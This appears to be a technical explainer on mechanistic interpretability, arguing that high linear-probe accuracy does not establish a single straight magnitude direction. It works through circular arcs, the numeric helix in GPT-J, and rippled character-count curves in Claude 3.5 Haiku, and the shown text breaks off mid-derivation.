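# Why High Linear-Probe Accuracy Does Not Establish a Single Magnitude Direction

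## What a linear probe measures and what a single magnitude direction claims

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. Probes often do well when the property is a quantity, such as the size of a number, a person's age or the count of characters in a line of text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), for instance, reports that linear regressions on the activations of Mistral-7B, an open language model, predict the logarithm of a numeral with an R² above 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² does not establish that the model has a single magnitude direction, meaning one direction in its activation space with small numbers at one end and large numbers at the other.

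### Activations, probes and interventions

Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Every layer computes an output from that vector and adds the result to it, so x becomes x + layer(x). This running vector is called the residual stream, a term from the AI company Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In a model with eight billion parameters, it typically has 4,096 entries, so each activation h is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

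To study a quantity z, researchers average the activations of all inputs that share one value. This average is the centroid of that value, μ(z), and the centroids trace the centroid curve as z rises. Averaging removes much of what differs between the inputs, but it also hides structure. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) points out that centroids can vary mostly along one line while the activations behind each centroid form several separate clusters. The usual tool for describing a set of centroids is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If the centroids lie on a straight line, one component is enough to describe how they vary.

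The probe is the formula ŷ = w·h + b. Fitting it means choosing the weight vector w and the constant b that minimise the squared error, and the quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. A probe that always outputs the mean ȳ scores 0. The vector w is the probe direction. Two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same prediction.

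Fitting a probe doesn't change the network's activations, but ablation and activation patching do. Ablation replaces part of an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with values from a run on a different input. In both cases, the experimenter then measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of patching affects what the experiment shows. Patching from an intact prompt into an altered one shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from the altered prompt into the intact one shows which activations are necessary for it.

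### Three claims inside one picture

The ruler picture combines three claims.

1. Decodability: the value is linearly decodable, so that some w and b make w·h + b close to z.
2. Straightness: the centroids lie on one line, μ(z) = μ0 + g(z)v, with a fixed direction v and a function g that rises with z. The spacing may be uneven, because g need not be linear.
3. Causal use: the model's computation reads position along v, so that moving an activation along v changes the output as a different value would.

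A probe tests only decodability. Suppose the centroids have the form

μ(z) = (αz + β) w/‖w‖² + r(z),

where α is not zero and r(z) is any path at right angles to w. The dot product with w removes r(z) and leaves w·μ(z) = αz + β, which a change of scale and constant turns into z itself. If r(z) is zero, the centroids lie on a line. If r(z) runs in circles, or doubles back, or wanders through a thousand dimensions, the fit is exactly as good.

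Part of the confusion comes from the word "linear", which has been used in two senses. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, note that the linear representation hypothesis has historically included the claim that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines. They found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. Each circle lies in a small flat subspace, which makes it linear in one sense, but the subspace has more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah concedes that an earlier definition from his own group had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale linearly. He counts successful linear probes as evidence for the second idea, which is compatible with multidimensional features.

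A linear probe can fit its training data perfectly whether or not the activations encode magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained a probe on 26 values in models with 4,096-dimensional activations and obtained R² = 1.0 at every layer. With so many more dimensions than values, some weight vector w will map almost any 26 centroids to any 26 targets, including the correct values in shuffled order. A good fit is therefore weak evidence until the probe is tested on data outside its training set. Bassi and Tomar trained probes to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary web text, and in three models R² fell from above 0.93 on the training data to between 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out examples. The Mistral-7B probes have an R² above 0.998 on fixed prompt formats, but their counterpart for numerals in scientific papers has an R² of 0.51.

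A good held-out score does not determine the shape of the activations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew points from a square and passed their two coordinates through a fixed non-linear map, then through a small network with random weights. They fitted a linear probe to recover the original coordinates. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe's R² was close to 1, even though the network was untrained. Plotted against the recovered coordinates, the activations of a wide random network formed a saddle. A network of the same design, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, had the same probe score, but its activations formed a flat plane.

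A model may not use information that a linear probe can decode from its activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned an image model to count black shapes, from 1 to 10. In the final layers, linear probes recovered the count from the tokens covering the shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same tokens were much less accurate, yet patching the tokens changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many sparsely active features and reports a similar result. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than ablating features that mattered only to the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, surveys some studies in which probes found features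 that the model uses and others in which they did not.

Patching along a single direction can change the output even when the network wasn't using that direction to tell the inputs apart. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an illusion. Suppose two inputs differ by δ along a direction d, which has no effect on later layers, and are the same along a perpendicular direction e, which does affect later layers. The mixed direction (d + e)/√2 separates the inputs because d does. Patching along it shifts the activation by δ/2 along both d and e, and the shift along e changes the output. A probe can also succeed on a quantity by detecting a related one, which *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests for separately and calls ownership.

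### An arc of a circle

A circular arc is the simplest curve on which a probe does well. Let the activation for the value θ be (cos θ, sin θ), with no noise, and let the values be evenly spaced from −π/2 to π/2. The centroids then form a semicircle, no part of which is straight.

The coordinate cos θ is the same for θ and −θ. It therefore has no correlation with θ, nor with sin θ, and the best linear probe puts all its weight on sin θ. With one useful predictor, R² is the squared correlation between that predictor and the target. Both θ and sin θ average to zero, which leaves three integrals:

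- Cov(θ, sin θ) = (1/π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = (1/π)[sin θ − θ cos θ] = 2/π
- Var(θ) = π²/12
- Var(sin θ) = 1/2

with every integral running from −π/2 to π/2. Hence

R² = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figure, 0.985, for character counts in a language model, where the centroids follow a more complicated curve.

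If the half circle represents values from 0 to 100, the probe's root-mean-square error is about 3.5. The probe predicts 9.5 for a true value of 0 and 90.5 for a true value of 100, because the arc turns away from the probe direction at both ends. On a scatterplot of predicted against true values, these errors appear as a slight S-shape, which is easy to overlook when R² is 0.986.

For an arc from −φ to φ the same steps give

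R² = 3(sin φ − φ cos φ)² / [φ⁴ (1/2 − sin 2φ/(4φ))].

| Arc | R² of the best linear probe | Share of centroid variance along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 0.999 | 96% |
| Half circle | 0.986 | 84% |
| Three quarters | 0.90 | 67% |
| Full circle | 0.61 | 50% |

On the full circle, the lowest and highest values map to the same point, so no probe can distinguish them. A linear probe still has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61.

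### The variance share along the probe direction

The last column of the table holds a number worth reporting beside R². To compute it, project every centroid onto the probe direction, take the variance of the projections, and divide by the total variance of the centroids over all dimensions:

share = wᵀCw / (‖w‖² tr C),

where C is the covariance matrix of the centroids and tr C is the sum of its diagonal. On the half circle, sin θ has variance 1/2 and cos θ has variance 1/2 − 4/π², about 0.095, so the share is 0.5/0.595, or 84%.

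A probe's R² can differ widely from the share of centroid variance along its direction because a regression can rescale its input. Suppose one coordinate of the centroids is exactly proportional to the value and has variance 1, while the coordinates at right angles to it have a combined variance of 9. The probe fits perfectly, and its direction holds 10% of the variance. If the first coordinate shrinks tenfold, a weight ten times as large keeps R² at 1, but the share drops to about 0.1%. In practice, only noise limits this rescaling, because large weights amplify it.

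Kutluozen and colleagues use a measure closely related to the share. They regress the activations on the known quantities, the reverse of what a probe does, and report the fraction of the activations' variance that the regression explains. This fraction is 0.83 for the half circle and 0.30 for the full circle. They applied the measure to DINOv3, a large image model, using synthetic scenes in which twelve position coordinates of people and animals were known. Probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 0.18 of the activations' variance. That gap doesn't measure curvature, because the activations also vary with everything else in the picture, and in one of the two drawing styles even the best twelve directions captured only 0.61 of the variance. Computing the share over the centroids of a single quantity avoids much of this problem, provided that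 the other content averages out.

A low share can also come from a tilted probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector along which a model represents a feature from the vector that reads it out, and the two need not be parallel. Suppose a value adds z·(1, 0) to the activation and an unrelated property adds f·(0.8, 0.6). The probe direction (0.6, −0.8) cancels the unrelated property and returns 0.6z, which determines z exactly. If f has the same average for every value, the centroids lie on a straight line along (1, 0), but only 0.6², or 36%, of their variance lies along the probe direction. PCA on the centroids reveals the tilt, because the first component holds 100% of the variance. No single direction can hold more than the first component, so the probe's share is best compared with that component's share.

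A high share also calls for some caution. The 16% that the half circle leaves over makes the path a curve, though it could pass for noise around a line. Olah similarly warns in the *Circuits Updates* that when a curve looks clean in its first few principal components, the small remaining ones may be essential to the distances between its points.

A linear probe can have the same R² and the same errors whether the centroids lie on a curve or on a straight line. If the half circle's centroids are moved onto a straight line, at the positions sin θ, the probe still uses the same coordinate as before. Its predictions, S-shaped errors and R² of 0.986 therefore stay the same, while the share of the centroids' variance along the probe direction rises from 84% to 100%. An analyst who infers a straight line from the R² would be wrong about the half circle, and one who infers a curve from the S-shaped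 errors would be wrong about the line, where only the spacing is irregular. Noise can also make a straight line look curved, because centroids estimated from a limited number of inputs scatter to either side of it.

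## Numbers on a helix in GPT-J

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, form what they call a generalized helix. The activations advance along a magnitude direction while turning around several circles at once. A linear probe can recover the number from the straight part alone, but most of the effect on the model's addition comes from the circles.

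### Finding the line and the circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360, each of which is a single token, and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits the activations into waves that each repeat after a fixed count of numbers, called the period. The spectrum had sharp peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. The peak at period 2 vanished when they added one more number to the sample, but later tests showed that this period affects the output.

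In a PCA of the same activations, the first component jumped at 100, so the analysis covers only the numbers 0 to 99. Over that range the first component rises almost in a straight line. The distance between two numbers' activations increases with the difference between the numbers, but over the full range it grows more slowly than the difference, as it would along a curved path.

Fourier peaks are weak evidence on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same three peaks in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in a training corpus. They also trained several models of about 300 million parameters on identical text. In a transformer, a linear classifier recovered the last digit from a number's embedding with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older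 recurrent design, had a larger peak at period 10, yet the classifier did no better than chance. The peak reflects how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are. Whether a classifier can separate the digits also depends on how much the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary, and in the LSTM that variation was too large for the classifier to tell the digits apart.

Kantamneni and Tegmark went on to fit the whole shape. Their formula for the activation of the number a is

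h(a) = C·B(a),

where B(a) is a list of nine functions: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C has one column per function, which sets the direction and length of that function's contribution in activation space. The authors chose the period 100 because it was strong in the spectrum and because our numerals are in base 10. They estimated C by linear regression on the first 100 principal components and mapped the result back to the full 4,096 dimensions. The longer the period, the larger its circle tends to be. Most columns of C are close to right angles with one another, but the sine of period 100 points partly along the linear column, which affects how to read the patching results.

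### A line and one circle, with numbers

A helix with a single circle shows what a probe picks up from such a shape. Let

h(a) = (ca, r cos(2πa/10), r sin(2πa/10)), for a = 0, 1, ..., 99.

The numbers increase along the first axis and complete one turn every ten steps. Without noise, a linear probe has an R² of 1 for any c above 0, because it can rescale the first coordinate.

Now set c = 0.01r and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05r to each coordinate. The numbers 0 to 99 have a variance of (100² − 1)/12 = 833.25, which gives:

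- signal variance along the line: 0.0001r² × 833.25 ≈ 0.083r²
- signal variance on the circle: r²/2 + r²/2 = r²
- noise variance along the line: 0.0025r²

The line holds 0.083/1.083 of the signal variance, or 7.7%. A probe that uses the line alone reaches

R² = 0.0833 / (0.0833 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.97,

and adding the two circular coordinates barely improves it.

A network might use the circle because it helps recover exact numbers. With the same values, neighbouring numbers lie 0.01r apart along the line, a fifth of the noise, so the probe's typical error is about 5. Rounding its output to the nearest whole number gives the right answer less than one time in ten. On the circle, neighbouring digits are 2r sin(π/10) ≈ 0.62r apart, more than twelve times the noise, so the last digit is practically always clear. A decoder could take the last digit from the circle and use the line only to choose among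 the ten numbers that end in it, which would give the exact number about 70% of the time.

### Patching the fitted shape into the model

To find out which parts of the helix affect addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark adapted a method from Engels and colleagues, who had patched fitted circles for weekdays and months into language models. Take the problems 47 + 38 and 12 + 38. GPT-J runs on the second problem, but at one layer the experimenter replaces the activation on the token "12" with the fitted value for 47. The experimenter then measures how much this raises the logit of 85, which is the model's raw score for that answer before conversion to a probability. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems and reported each fit at the layer where it had the largest effect.

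They compared the helix with the true activation for the right number, the four circles fitted without a linear term, the first nine principal components of the true activation, and a polynomial with terms a, a², …, a⁹. The last column below gives the R² of the best linear probe for a on the noise-free reconstruction, calculated from the functions in each fit.

| Patched activation | Logits restored | Share of full effect | Probe R² |
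|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8.34 | 100% | – |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 | 86% | 1 |
| Four circles, no line | 6.83 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% | – |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 37% | 1 |

The 0.62 takes a few lines to derive. All four periods divide 100, so over the numbers 0 to 99 the sines and cosines of different periods are uncorrelated, and their contributions to R² simply add up. For one period T and N numbers, the sum of a geometric-type series gives

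Σ a·exp(2πia/T) = N / (exp(2πi/T) − 1),

which has magnitude N/(2 sin(π/T)). Dividing by N and squaring gives 1/(4 sin²(π/T)), the sum of the squared covariances of a with the cosine and the sine. Each of these has variance 1/2, and a has variance (N² − 1)/12, so

R² = 6 / [(N² − 1) sin²(π/T)].

At period 2 the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine has variance 1, which halves the result. With N = 100 the contributions are:

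- period 100: 0.608
- period 10: 0.0063
- period 5: 0.0017
- period 2: 0.0003

The total is 0.617. Nearly all of it comes from the period-100 circle, which the numbers 0 to 99 go around once. That circle's share is close to the first section's 0.61 for a full circle.

A reconstruction with higher probe accuracy can have a smaller causal effect. A probe can recover the number perfectly from the polynomial reconstruction, but that reconstruction restores 37% of the effect. The circles restore 82%, even though a probe reaches an R² of only 0.62 on them. Adding the linear term to the circles raises R² from 0.62 to 1 and increases the effect by 0.38 logits.

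Comparing the polynomial with the helix also gives a rough estimate of how much the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 affect the logits. A polynomial of degree nine can follow a straight line and one slow turn of period 100, but not the ten or more turns of the shorter periods. The polynomial's effect is 4.1 logits smaller than the helix's, a difference of more than half the helix's total. A linear probe using only these three circles has an R² of 0.008. The estimate is rough because effects on a logit may not be additive and the best layer may differ between fits.

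The small gain from the linear term doesn't show that GPT-J makes no use of the linear direction. When the regression has no linear term, least squares replaces it with the best available mixture of sines and cosines, which reproduces 62% of its variance. The overlap between the linear column and the sine of period 100 is further evidence of this substitution. A reconstruction "without the line" therefore still moves along the linear direction. Its errors are mainly near the two ends of the range, because 0 and 99 are neighbours on the largest circle. The comparison still shows that GPT-J can recover most of what it needs for addition without an exactly straight term. Measuring the linear direction's own contribution would require changing only the part of it that is at right angles to the circles.

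The measure is how much a patch raises the right answer's logit, so a patch can score well even if another answer still has the highest logit.

### Controls and other tasks

A fit with nine functions might succeed just because it is flexible. To check this, Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, and the resulting helix had no causal effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%. The helix and the circles still restored more than the principal components did. To test continuity, they fitted a helix of period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the omitted numbers onto it. Each landed near its expected position. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95.

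The helix restored more than the same number of principal components did, so the directions with the most variance are not the ones that matter most for addition. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. This result supports the helix as a whole, but the experiment removed the line and the circles together, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing each.

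The patching results also held for Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kumar and colleagues later compared more shapes in the same three models and found that a ribbon or torus fits better than a plain helix.

The helix has less of an advantage on other tasks. The table shows the logits restored in GPT-J, again at the best layer for each fit.

| Task | True activation | Helix | Four circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
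|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may hold further structure that these tasks rely on. Division is the most informative result about magnitude. The smooth polynomial restores exactly as much as the helix on this task, which makes sense because the quotient changes only once every five numbers and depends little on the last digit. The model can thus rely mainly on the short-period circles for one task and mainly on the slow, smooth part of the same activations for another.

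### The Clock account of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating circles, like turning the hand of a clock. Other researchers had described this Clock algorithm in small transformers trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. Their account of addition in GPT-J has four steps.

1. The tokens for a and b each carry a helix for their own number.
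2. A few attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, move both helices to the last token of the prompt. Most of these heads are in layers 9 to 14.
3. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine the two into a helix for a + b. An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's vector separately, and its units are called neurons.
4. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27 convert the new helix into a logit for each possible answer.

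For 47 + 38, the combination amounts to adding angles on each circle:

- Period 2: 180° + 0° = 180°, so the sum is odd.
- Period 5: 144° + 216° = 360°, so it is divisible by 5.
- Period 10: 252° + 288° = 540°, which is the same as 180°, so it ends in 5.
- Period 100: 169.2° + 136.8° = 306°, which corresponds to 85.

Sums can be as large as 198, and 85 and 185 have the same four angles. The linear term could distinguish them even with an error of several tens, because a rough estimate of size is enough.

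Adding angles is harder for a network than adding positions. If both numbers lie on a line, the sum of their vectors is already the right answer, because ca + cb = c(a + b). Turning a circle requires products, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and a transformer needs its non-linear components to compute them. What the circles offer in return is tolerance of noise. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the angle can be off by almost 18° and still point to the right digit. A line that has to distinguish a hundred numbers has no such margin.

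To test addition along a line, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, added the positions of pairs of numbers, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closest to the position of the right answer. This method was correct on fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was correct on more than 80%.

A short calculation gives about the same figure. The numbers have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an R² of 0.997 corresponds to an error of √0.003 × 28.9 ≈ 1.6 per number and, if errors are independent, 2.2 for a sum of two. If the errors are also normally distributed, the sum falls within half a unit of the correct answer about 18% of the time. Getting 95% of the sums right would require an R² of about 0.99996. An R² of 0.997 is therefore far too low for exact arithmetic, even though the fit looks close to perfect on a scatterplot.

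The evidence for the individual steps is strongest at the last token. At some layers, patching in a fitted nine-parameter helix for a + b restored more than a 27-dimensional PCA reconstruction did. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 of its 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' effect. The inputs to the most influential neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, mostly with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With those inputs replaced by fitted waves and all other neurons held at their averages, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the actual inputs.

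GPT-J's mistakes also fit the helix account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Noise on a line would mostly produce errors of 1 or 2. An error of exactly 10 leaves the position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged and shifts it only on the slowest circle. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in problems that require a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause. The paper attributes these errors to the final conversion to logits.

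The account is incomplete at step 3, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines inside the MLPs. They note that small transformers sometimes learn a different method for modular addition, the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b also explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they suspect this is because Llama's MLP design is different.

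### Digit circles and heuristics

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give a different account of the circles, in which the models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to map a number's activation to the point (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)) for each digit d, then rebuilt the number from the predicted digits. They recovered every digit for 91% of held-out numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was far lower in other bases, and using a single circle for the entire value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

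For the last digit, this circle is the helix's circle of period 10. For the tens digit the two accounts differ. On a digit circle, 40 and 49 share one point and 50 lies 36° further on, whereas on a circle of period 100 every number advances by 3.6°. But the probes can't easily tell these apart. A noise-free circle of period 100 explains

[sin(π/10) / (10 sin(π/100))]² ≈ 0.97

of the variance of the tens-digit circle, and the nearest digit is correct for all hundred numbers. A digit probe could thus succeed on the smooth helix, just as a linear probe can.

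Levy and Geva also intervened on prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" by reversing the two circular coordinates of one digit. This should change the digit by 5, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half of the outputs were close to it. An equivalent edit along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The circles matter more here than the line, but most edits still failed, perhaps because the model also represents the number in other forms or had already copied it to other tokens.

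The helix suggests another possible reason for the failures. Changing a number by 5 turns the circle of period 10 halfway around, but it also switches the number between odd and even. An edit that flips only the period-10 circle leaves the period-2 circle at the old parity, so the two circles are inconsistent. Changing a number by 50 turns the period-100 circle halfway around and leaves the three circles with shorter periods unchanged. Both accounts therefore predict the same edit for the tens digit, so it can't be used to test between them.

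Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, doubt that language models do arithmetic with a single algorithm. They studied single neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and describe the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", each a simple rule in one or more neurons. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the answers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even or has a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Many such small effects add up to give the correct answer the highest logit.

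They selected the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to a heuristic from their list. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it applies to, and by less on other problems. One would expect a partial drop if each problem draws on several heuristics. However, the researchers defined the categories by inspecting activation patterns themselves, and they accepted a match once the overlap passed 0.6.

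Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as part of a larger mechanism. The two descriptions overlap considerably, because a circle of period 2 would produce a neuron that responds to even numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also found periodic neurons. Neurons that respond to a range of values are also evidence about the shape of the representation. A neuron in GPT-J applies a non-linear function to one weighted sum of the activation. If the numbers lay on a straight line, a single threshold could select all numbers above or below a point, but it could not select only those from 40 to 60. On a curve such as the circle of period 100, a single threshold cuts off an arc, which is a range of neighbouring values. The remaining disagreement is whether these neurons add angles or contribute separate rules that happen to work together.

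### Whether models compute along the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a circle in a model's activations implies that the model calculates by moving around that circle. The study asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Engels and colleagues had concluded from patching that language models use their circle of twelve months to answer such questions. The obvious mechanism would be to start at August and rotate six steps.

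Llama 3.1 8B instead adds ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues first located where the model combines the month and the offset. They trained a procedure to find a low-dimensional subspace where patching has the same effect on the answer as changing a given variable. Up to the MLP of layer 18, such patches could change the input month or the offset separately with more than 95% success. After that MLP, the success rate for the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patches of the resulting month began to work. However, a probe for the circle of months found no reliable circle at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined its inputs.

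They then patched activations between tasks. When they moved the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14. The patched model also gave different numbers for sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which a circle with a period of twelve could not distinguish. Over 60% of such patches produced the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high as successes. One would expect such errors, such as 114 instead of 14, from circles with periods up to 100, because they do not determine the hundreds digit.

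The result changes how one should read the earlier patching of month circles. Replacing a point on the circle of twelve changes which month the model takes as input, so the answer changes accordingly, whether the model then rotates the circle or looks up the month's number. Similarly, patching GPT-J's number tokens establishes that the fitted helix carries the information addition needs, but not how the model adds. Evidence for that has to come from the layers that combine the numbers.

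In Llama 3.1 8B, that evidence favours circular representations of numbers. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of its total, and grouped them by period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its period, and the group's outputs add up to a vector that points at the angle of the sum. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums, and in the calendar tasks about 17 of the 28 take one factor from each input. This is a plausible source of the products needed for rotation around a circle, though in plain addition both factors respond to both numbers.

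Direct steering gave weaker support. Feucht and colleagues trained the circle probes only on addition, then used them to set a new sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted to the intended targets, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold. They think this suggests that these features alone may not fully override the later layers.

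## Character counts on a rippled curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The numbers in GPT-J's addition problems appear in the prompt, but a model counting the characters in a line of text has to work out the number itself. Gurnee and colleagues studied such a count in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model decided where to break lines. A linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly, yet the centroids for the different counts follow a curve that bends through six dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the width of the line.

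### The line-breaking task

Many documents, such as old emails and scanned articles, have lines of limited width. A model that continues such a text should predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. Tokens carry no label for their length, so the model has to estimate how many characters the current line holds, how wide the earlier lines were, and how long the next word will be.

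Much of the study uses a single prompt, a sentence wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a newline. In a second version, the line is about element 50, and the next word, "tin", fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

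For the larger dataset, Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed every newline, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapts to all of them, and by the third line it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability. A token's character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own.

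A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. The paper states that this does not mean the model represents the count along a single line. Even on a half circle without noise, a linear probe predicts position along the curve with an R² of 0.986.

If each width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33, so an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of 4 characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier at the same depth to choose among the 150 possible counts. Although the classifier can treat every count separately, its root-mean-square error is 5 characters.

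The researchers began with one-dimensional regression probes, and they report that they made little further progress with probing and patching alone. They did not yet know that the model keeps the line width separate from the character count, or that it stores the width only on newline tokens.

### The shape of the curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 centroids. Capturing 95% of their variance takes six principal components, whereas points on a straight line would need only one. The centroids look like a helix when plotted in the first three components and form a more complicated twist in the next three.

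The bends also appear in a table of cosine similarities between the centroids, with the counts along both axes. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Similarity is high along the diagonal because neighbouring counts have similar centroids. Further from the diagonal it turns negative, and further still it becomes positive again. The paper calls this pattern "ringing", a term from signal processing. The weight vectors of the 150-way classifier show it too, as do the directions of ten features that are each active over their own range of counts.

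On Haiku's curve, the cosine similarity between a fixed point and a second point falls and then rises again as the second point moves away. This ringing rules out a straight line, which R² cannot do. If the points lay on a straight line, the angle between them, seen from the origin, would never shrink as they moved apart, so their cosine similarity would never rise.

### Why few dimensions produce ripples

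Suppose a model must represent neighbouring character counts with similar vectors and all other pairs with vectors at right angles. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but six dimensions have too few mutually perpendicular directions, so the vectors for some distant counts must overlap.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with 150 unit vectors arranged in a circle to avoid end points. Each vector is similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. Projecting the vectors onto the five eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues gives the best five-dimensional approximation to the original similarities, and produces a curve with ripples.

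Fourier analysis explains the ripples. Each row of the similarity matrix has the same peak, shifted one place from the row above, so the matrix's eigenvectors are waves around the circle. Each wave's eigenvalue is its strength in the peak. For a single smooth peak, the slowest waves are the strongest, so the five that are kept are a constant, a sine and cosine with one cycle, and a sine and cosine with two. A narrow peak also needs faster waves to cancel the slow ones away from the peak. Without the faster waves, the slow ones remain visible there as ripples.

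If the original peak is very narrow, the five waves have almost equal strength, and the point at angle θ is

v(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5.

The similarity of two points an angle Δ apart is then

s(Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

| Places apart on the circle | Angle | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 |
| 15 | 36° | 0.65 |
| 30 | 72° | 0 |
| 44 | 106° | −0.25 |
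| 60 | 144° | 0 |
| 75 | 180° | 0.20 |

A broader peak gives the faster waves less weight and makes the ripples shallower.

The same formula shows how a linear probe can succeed on a rippled curve. Real counts have a beginning and an end, so let them cover only three quarters of the circle, with θ running from −3π/4 to 3π/4. By symmetry, the best linear probe uses only sin θ and sin 2θ. The quantities it needs are:

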